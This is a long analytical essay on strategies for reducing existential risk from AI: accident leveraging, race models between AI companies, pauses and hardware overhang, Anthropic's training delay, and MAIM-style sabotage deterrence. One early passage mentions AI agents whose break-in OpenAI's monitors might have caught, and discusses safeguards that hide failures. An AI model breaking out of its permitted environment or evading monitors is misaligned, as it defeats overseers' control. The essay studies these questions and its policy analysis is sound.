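A simple count of lives, however, favors allowing the accident, and so strongly that it should arouse suspicion. Suppose the accident would kill 500,000 people, and a ban would remove a 10% chance that all 8 billion people die. A ban would then save 800 million lives on average, so allowing the accident looks worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,600 chance of causing a ban. But if the accident instead led governments to do something that raised the later danger from 10% to 10.01%, another 800,000 people would die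 on average. Nobody can predict politics that precisely, so the deaths from the accident are the only fairly certain part of the plan. Withholding a safeguard because of such a prediction is an extreme case of second-guessing.

*AI Survival Stories* doesn't go that far. It accepts that preventing a particular accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and that the accident's direct harm also matters. It recommends accident leveraging, which means working to make sure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban on dangerous research. Much of this work involves no sacrifice. Campaigners can draft laws in advance, explain to politicians what happened, and hold the whole industry responsible instead of one careless company. The paper also mentions that people might fake an accident to bring about a ban, but if the hoax were exposed, people would doubt the next real warning.

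The paper is less convincing when it suggests that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences beforehand, partly because liability prevents fewer accidents. That preference means accepting harm so that people can learn from it. Liability also can't deal with the most important kind of accident, one that kills everyone, because no one would survive to sue.

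Someone who wanted an existential catastrophe would welcome safety researchers abandoning safeguards that work, and would also welcome safeguards that hide small failures without fixing their causes. The climbing argument is a good reason to look for safeguards that hide failures, and to ask whether any given measure will still work on a stronger system and whether people will find out what it prevented. If OpenAI's monitors had caught the agents in time and the company had published what they caught, everyone else could have learned most of the lesson without the break-in.

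Policies can also limit the growth in AI's power directly, without an accident having to happen first. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. OpenAI's policy of pausing at a critical level of cybersecurity risk worked somewhat like this, since the company could establish that Astra had reached that level without waiting for Astra to attack anyone.

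## Joining the AI race and slowing it down, both in the name of safety

A developer that pauses its research gives up speed for safety. Some people who feared AI instead founded companies to build it, hoping to get there before developers they trusted less. Someone who wanted more existential risk would want several rivals to build powerful AI early, so they would probably support the founders and oppose the delays. Models of races and delays help show when a new company would instead make a race safer, or a badly designed delay would make it more dangerous.

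### Why people who feared AI built it

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others launched OpenAI that December. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI acknowledged that a race late in development could leave no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

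Several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), one of the founders, explains their reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They thought that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. So they tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and to make safety something that companies compete on. He calls this a race to the top. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way it works. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

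That is only Amodei's account, but the mechanism is plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic's example leads rivals towards better practices, but objects that it also leads them to race towards superintelligence. A company in second place could also set a good example, so the race to the top doesn't require Anthropic to lead the race to superintelligence.

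A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* goes further and charges that the AI safety community created the race. They say that the leading companies all came out of AI safety and that ChatGPT attracted billions from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The commenter also mentions a professor in Beijing who was urging China to go all in. "Created" is probably too strong, since Google was already working on AI and even ChatGPT's critics put its effect at weeks or months. But the founders' reasoning can justify any number of companies. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start another. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Musk, alarmed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, went on to try to build AGI himself and control as much of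 it as he could.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a refined version of the plan, in which safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, stop just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. They release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to ordinary racing, because anyone who thinks they are the good guys can follow the same plan. In an answer that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would prefer a pause by everyone or, failing that, by the most safety-minded companies. Until either pause happens, however, the plan looks the same to outsiders as a plan to win the race.

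### How a race wears safety down

In the best-known model of the problem, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Teams differ in enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. At full enmity, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

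Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and one is ahead by 0.4. At full enmity, the weaker team would give up all its safety to win. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. If enmity is half as strong, the weaker team won't go below 0.4, because a riskier victory would be worth less to it than the leader's safer one. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

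The next table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's assumptions, with full enmity and each team's ability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race closer. The average gap between the best team and the runner-up falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so the winner has less room to slow down for safety.

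Knowing more about the teams' abilities also makes the race more dangerous. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability have no reason to cut safety, since each may already be well ahead and would be taking a risk for nothing. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, which forces stronger teams to cut some too. When every team knows every team's ability, those that are nearly equal cut safety almost to zero.

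This doesn't mean that companies should hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model of two firms, which Gan (2026) describes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. So knowing about rivals' progress may be harmful while companies are racing but useful once they are trying to keep an agreement.

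### What a third company adds

Gan's own model quantifies competition between AI companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level.

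A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all of them, but a company that speeds up considers only its own share of the added danger. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning the market. In the main example, three racing companies each accept another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

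| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for every company | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that three companies would spend half their computing on research. When Gan started from 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cut the risk to about 4%. Less of the gap between racing and a common rule then came from competition for the market, and more came from the companies' disregard for the danger they impose on each other.

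The table gives a rough test for the race to the top. If a third company joins two that are already racing, the risk rises from 53% to 75%. If all three spend 25% of their computing on safety research instead of 5%, Gan calculates that the risk is 54%. So in this model the newcomer would have to increase its own safety research fivefold, and persuade the other two to do the same, to roughly offset the risk it added by joining. The model doesn't include one company's influence on another's safety research, so it can't show whether a newcomer could do this. Recruits who mention a responsible practice in their rejection letters may help, but a fivefold increase is a demanding standard.

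Gan reaches the surprising result that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read whatever they publish.

### Whether anyone gains by racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should build AGI before its competitors because doing so is in its national interest. The view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever has sole control of it can dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gains that control, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that slowing AI would also slow the safety research that depends on powerful models.

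On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which the paper illustrates with payoffs to countries A and B:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

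Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is much more dangerous than these payoffs suggest. A hurried developer may lose control of its AI or misuse it. Rivals may start a war to stop the likely winner, and rapid change may weaken society's ability to cope. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one is little reason to dismiss the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate the rest.

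Their argument changes the structure of the game. Suppose, for illustration, that the added danger from any race lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 points. A country that races alone then gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If both race, each gets 0, while a country that holds back alone gets −2. Racing is still the best response to a rival who is certain to race, but not to one who will hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The paper therefore recommends trying to influence the rival's choice, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

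The argument is weaker for companies. A company that holds back may lose its market long before anyone builds AGI, and a bankrupt company can't reward its rivals for cooperating. That is a reason for governments to set the terms.

### When waiting lowers the risk

Slowing AI development instead of joining the race also carries existential risk. Superintelligent AI might remove other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts each year without it as another year of exposure to them. A year's delay therefore lowers total risk if preparation during that year reduces the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add.

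Suppose that AI built today would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, and that safe AI would end all other existential risks. The first year of waiting cuts the AI risk by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9 points, and so on. The best time to stop waiting is when another year would reduce the AI risk by less than the risk from other sources during that year. This calculation ignores the small chance that two catastrophes would overlap.

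| Other risks per year | Best wait | AI risk by then | Other risks run while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 years | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5% | 7 years | 4.8% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| 2% | None | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply that existential risks other than AI add up to about 1 in 15 over a century, or roughly 0.07% a year. That is close to the first row and favours a long wait. But the result depends just as much on how fast preparation reduces AI risk. If a year of preparation removed only a hundredth of the AI risk, the first year would cut it by 0.1 percentage points, and other risks of 0.1% a year would cancel out any gain from waiting.

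The dispute about pauses is largely about this pace. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about how dangerous ones would behave, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown will probably have to be international. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal.

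If China carried on regardless, a long American delay might only change who builds the dangerous system. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This effect weakens as Chinese companies get better at their own research.

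Delay does harm that this calculation leaves out. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying medical research would cause many such deaths. Those deaths are a serious reason to want AI sooner, but not a reason to think that delay raises existential risk.

A permanent delay, however, would itself be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would scare off investors and that progress would be hard to restart. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a stop lasting for an extremely long time. If AI is as useful as its supporters expect, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace's view seems more likely, since a lull in investment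 might last for years, but a permanent stop would require every later generation to make the same choice.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Another objection to a pause is that progress would be faster afterward. If developers stop training larger models but manufacturers keep making chips, computing power accumulates. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once and may pass through several levels of capability before anyone has studied the first. People call this a hardware overhang.

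Gan's model includes the effect. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the power used for research doubles the speed of progress. After a year's pause, companies could therefore restart at twice the speed. If they paused for 12 months at the start of the 18-month period, they would then need about 11 months to do the work that would otherwise have taken 18. The period would end about 5 months later than without the pause, not 12.

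The pause would still lower the risk in this model, because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan sets up the model so that a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40% if computing power stops growing during the pause. If chips pile up as usual, the same equations give about 52%. This overhang therefore removes about a third of the benefit. If safety researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only expose the companies to the danger for longer, and Gan finds that nobody in the model would then choose to slow down.

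A gradual restart would avoid much of the jump. A government could raise the amount of computing allowed for research in small steps, or limit chip production as well as training. Raising the allowance in steps depends on developers obeying when they would gain the most from cheating, because a company with a warehouse of idle chips could get far ahead in a few weeks.

A pause could let chips pile up (the overhang) or cause investment to collapse. Both are reasonable objections to pausing, but they can't both apply in full. If investors leave, they will stop paying for chips and fewer will pile up, and if they keep paying, they evidently still expect AI to continue.

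### Six weeks at Anthropic

In *Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, because it had decided to require a higher standard than it had reached. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

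The next day, Lifland reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. He thought this was slightly too low. The estimate comes from the group's modelling of AI progress and assumes that Anthropic delays pretraining while the rest of its research and development continues.

Delaying the large run by 42 days would therefore set Anthropic back by only 2 or 3 days, because its researchers can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments with the help of the models they already have, then start the run in January with a better design. They lose only the extra progress they would have made with the new model. If that model would have sped up their work by 6% during those six weeks, for instance, they would lose 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days.

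A different measure in the same essay might achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland reports that continuing this throughout the rapid phase of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The shorter wait has the larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

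The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, but the delay could also affect how dangerous they are. Better security might stop a thief from getting the next model's weights, which would protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also says that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

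The estimate also leaves out the example the delay sets for rivals, which could matter more than everything else. In Gan's main example, slowing the whole industry by 2.5 days would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74.8%. A common rule would lower it to 6%. If Anthropic's delay made such a rule even 1 percentage point more likely, the risk would fall by about 0.7 points, roughly four times the reduction from the 2.5-day slowdown.

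The example could also backfire. Legislators might conclude that they can trust companies to slow down on their own, and rivals might use the six weeks to catch up. According to an article that Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic itself once argued that a pause by a single company would change which company led without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

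So far there is talk of common limits, but no sign that rivals are copying the delay. Goertzel reports that Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's first essay in September, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord does not cover speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Nothing shows that he was responding to Anthropic's delay. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think his proposal would help but that companies could game it.

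In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving suggests a way to make the example stronger. One company would stop capability research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Rivals would then know that their choice determines how long the pause lasts. Anthropic's delay doesn't work like this, because Amodei gave a planned restart in January that didn't depend on anyone else. Irving concedes that it is also harder to get a company to agree to a conditional pause, since somebody has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others are following.

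### What someone who wanted more risk would choose

Someone who believed Gan's model and wanted to raise the risk would start a new AI company rather than slow down an existing one. In the model, a third racing company raises the risk from 53% to 75%. If one of the three almost stops its capability research, the other two also slow down a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that would come from requiring the same restraint of all three.

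Whether founding a particular company raises or lowers the risk depends on who would have taken its place. Suppose a cautious founder enters a two-company race and then does almost no capability research, which leaves the risk at 57%. The founder has raised the risk from 53% if nobody else would have entered, but lowered it from 75% if a reckless company would have. With these numbers, founding the company lowers the risk on average if there was more than about an 18% chance that a reckless company would otherwise have entered.

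A company can easily pass that test, but only if it holds back. A founder who races like everyone else leaves the risk at 75%, no better than the reckless company. Anthropic is much closer to racing than to holding back. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The case for having founded Anthropic therefore rests mainly on the safety of its own models and on how far it has changed its rivals' behaviour.

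The effect of a delay also depends on which team delays. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety is limited by its lead. If the leader wastes part of a 0.4 lead and ends up 0.3 ahead, the chance of disaster at full enmity rises from 60% to 70%. A delay by the team in second place lowers it. But the lead is what allows the leader to be safe, so time it spends on safety isn't wasted. By this standard, Anthropic's six weeks are well spent if its alignment and security improve by January, and otherwise they mostly help whoever is behind.

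Someone who wanted more risk might therefore support a pause by the most careful company alone. That company would learn little while its rivals caught up and chips accumulated for the restart. They would have the most reason to oppose a limit on the speed of development that bound every company, because it would remove the reward for racing and give safety researchers time to work.

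## Threatening to raise the risk in order to lower it

People who founded AI companies because they feared AI hoped their own company would make the race safer. By contrast, a government that makes a nuclear threat deliberately makes a catastrophe more likely and counts on its rival to give way before one happens. Strategists worked out the logic of such threats during the Cold War, and some people now want to use something similar to stop countries from rushing to build superintelligent AI.

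### Two climbers at a crevasse

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country could instead threaten to raise the risk of war. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his illustration from *Arms and Influence*, in which two climbers, roped together, argue at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the jumper would die too. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, without having to decide to fall. Each step she takes makes it more likely that both will die, and her partner can end the danger by giving in.

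Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", which is also the title of a chapter in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). A government can make such a threat by putting its forces on alert or sending warships close to a rival's. Both steps give accidents and misunderstandings more chances to start a war, even though the government hasn't decided to start one. The government can also adjust the size of its threat. Although it can't start only part of a nuclear war, it can choose how much risk of one to accept, such as a one in ten chance.

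A policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for security scholars, points out that this strategy assumes a strong possibility of accidental war. If leaders keep full control until the last moment, and no sane leader would choose war, the rival has little to fear. A government that wants its threat to work must therefore give up some control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention an extreme form of this, the Soviet "dead hand" system, as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

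### October 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade. The blockade brought American warships up against Soviet vessels while an invasion force gathered in Florida. It couldn't remove the missiles already in Cuba, but the longer the standoff went on, the more likely it was that somebody would start shooting. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles.

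Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Much of the danger was outside Kennedy's control. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. The same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped to calm him. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing. Few people outside Russia knew the story before 2002.

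Kennedy's military chiefs had urged him to bomb the missile sites and invade. They didn't know that the Soviet force in Cuba also had about 100 smaller nuclear weapons, many of them meant for use against an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned this only at a conference in Havana in 1992. So the Americans were deciding how much risk to take without knowing about one of its main sources.

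The threat also wasn't the only cause of the outcome. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. His administration hid the promise about Turkey, so for years people who studied the crisis could easily have overestimated how much a threat achieves without a concession.

### When a threat lowers the risk

Let *b* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody makes a threat, *r* the chance that the threat itself causes a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that the rival yields, which removes the original danger. A catastrophe can happen in two ways. Either the threat causes one, or the threat passes off safely, the rival doesn't yield, and the original danger materialises. The total risk is therefore

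*r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*) × *b*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *b* at 20% throughout.

| Risk the threat creates (*r*) | Chance the rival yields (*s*) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | – | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 18.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 20.2% |
| 5% | 50% | 14.5% |
| 15% | 80% | 18.4% |

The two 5% threats are identical except for the rival's response, but one lowers the total risk by more than a quarter and the other raises it slightly. A 5% threat breaks even when *s* is about 21%. In general, *s* must be greater than

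[*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)],

which is the odds that the threat causes a catastrophe divided by the odds of one without it. A bigger threat isn't necessarily better, even if it is more persuasive. In the table, raising *r* from 5% to 15% makes the rival much more likely to yield but leaves the total risk higher.

If *r* is as large as *b*, the threat can't lower the risk even when the rival is certain to yield. If Kennedy was right that the chance of war was at least one in three, his blockade of Cuba made war less likely only if leaving the missiles there would have carried an even greater chance. He feared that Khrushchev would move against West Berlin next, but McNamara told colleagues during the crisis that the missiles barely changed the military balance. Kennedy also had reasons to act besides reducing the chance of war, such as keeping allies' trust.

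The harm from a threat doesn't depend on the rival's response, but all of the benefit does. Making a threat is therefore a pure case of second-guessing, and nobody can know *s* in advance. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) measured something like it for language models playing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level, and the rate fell to 18% for actions at or above the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. With *b* at 20% and *r* at 5%, those rates would give total risks of about 19% and 21%, so the threat would slightly lower the risk in the first case and slightly raise it in the second. Language models playing a game are poor evidence about governments, but these figures show that a small change in *s* can determine whether a threat helps or harms. The few threats that worked came from players that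 had already shown they would follow through, which in a real crisis means raising *r* first.

### A threat against superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument. A country that alone controlled superintelligent AI might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals and dominate everyone else, and its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to do so. If the country lost control of the AI, its rivals would suffer too. So its rivals have strong reasons to disable such a project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

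The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is different. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, whereas a country practising MAIM would act before its rival's project was finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why waiting to retaliate wouldn't work. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth making only if the prize is greater than

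(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*,

where *I* is the cost of the strike, *D* the damage from retaliation and *π* the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If *π* is 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 102. If *π* is only 0.1, it must be worth more than 910, so weapons that can survive an attack make a first strike very unattractive. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser has nothing left to retaliate with, so the fear of retaliation restrains nobody.

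The formula for threats also applies to MAIM, with a few changes. Here *b* is the chance that a dash to superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *r* is the chance that threatening or disabling AI projects leads to a catastrophic war. *s* is the chance that the rival backs down or sabotage stops the dash. The published objections amount to reasons to think that *r* is high or *s* is low.

### Knowing when a rival is dashing

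Jason Ross Arnold's objection is about detection. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), his essay, describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that a dash for superintelligence was under way and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing than its American competitors. Fear of a sudden breakthrough makes both mistakes more likely, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to attack first.

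False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival is dashing in 2% of years, spies notice 90% of real dashes, and they raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. In any given year, the chance of a correct alarm is 1.8% and the chance of a false one is 4.9%, so nearly three alarms in four are false. Acting on a false alarm risks war without reducing the danger from AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They want governments to agree on inspections and other ways to check what rivals are doing, with the threat of sabotage as the incentive to agree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, thinks this is circular. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a government can't credibly threaten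 to punish something it can't see, and under this plan it could see rivals' projects only after the threat had worked.

### Where to draw the line

A deterrent also needs a red line, an act that will provoke a response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford thinks nuclear deterrence works partly because its red line is clear, since everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line for AI is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation with no people involved.

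MIRI objects that this line is very close to the disaster it is meant to prevent. Some people think recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals little time to notice and respond. A company can also approach the line gradually, by handing a little more of its research to AI each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. If so, companies have already begun this gradual approach.

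Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague red line can still be useful. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their red lines through continuing talks, and a mild early response could signal that a rival had gone too far.

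The power grid is a weak comparison, though. Someone who attacks a grid knows it is an attack, but a laboratory that improves its research tools may not know that a foreign government regards this as a bid for world domination. Vagueness does less to stop people who think their work is ordinary than to deter people who are deciding whether to do something hostile. It also increases *r*, because people doing what they think is ordinary work may cross the line by mistake.

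MIRI would draw the line earlier, at something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would reduce false alarms and leave more time to negotiate, but it would delay many of AI's benefits, so governments might be less willing to accept it.

### Why sabotage might not deter, and might escalate

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a further problem. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or carries on and has it sabotaged. If the sabotage might fail, carrying on looks better, so the threat gives the government little reason to stop.

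MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, and both sides still made progress, but more slowly. Two games are a small sample, and their results depend on what the designers assumed. If sabotage only delays a project, a government that believes world domination is at stake may accept the delay. Deterring that government would require threatening things other than AI, which MIRI expects would carry a much greater danger of war.

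Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, consider deterrence promising but identify a similar danger. If projects became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be military attack, a situation they call dangerously unstable. They also think deterrence would slow AI down rather than stop it for good. Still, the two sides would slow each other down instead of speeding up as they would in a race.

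Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even against a government determined to carry on. That government would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less dangerous research methods if its rivals saved their most severe threats for the most dangerous methods. If it ignored mild responses and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least learn what it intended.

Their most important reply is that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, so the baseline should include some risk of war. In the table, a 5% threat with a 20% chance of success raised the total risk from 20% to 20.2%. But suppose frightened governments would attack one another's projects even without a declared policy, with a 4% chance of a catastrophic war. If those attacks would not stop the dash, the risk without the policy is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.20, or 23.2%, and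 the same policy lowers it to 20.2%.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether governments would attack without such a policy. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that they would. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something apparently harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if AI ability were plainly exploding. If they are right, the danger is low now and would rise sharply late in a race, when clear lines of communication would be most useful.

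The calculation also treats every nuclear war as an existential catastrophe, though humanity might recover from one. If only a tenth of such wars would be existential catastrophes, a 5% chance of war adds about 0.5 percentage points to the existential risk, and even a threat with a 20% chance of success lowers the total from 20% to about 16.4%. Someone who counted only existential risk could therefore favour a threat that a person worried about every death would reject.

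### MIRI's comparison and RAND's alternatives

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), treats MAIM as a version of a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage". It rates this scenario and three others on four dangers.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI together, then do so | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
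| The United States races to control AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments leave AI mostly to companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the judgements of an organisation that wants a halt. It rates threats of sabotage as safer than an American race on two of the four dangers and equal on the other two, so even a critic of MAIM could prefer it to an all-out race. Compared with leaving AI to companies, the organisation rates MAIM as carrying less risk of loss of control and misuse but more risk of war.

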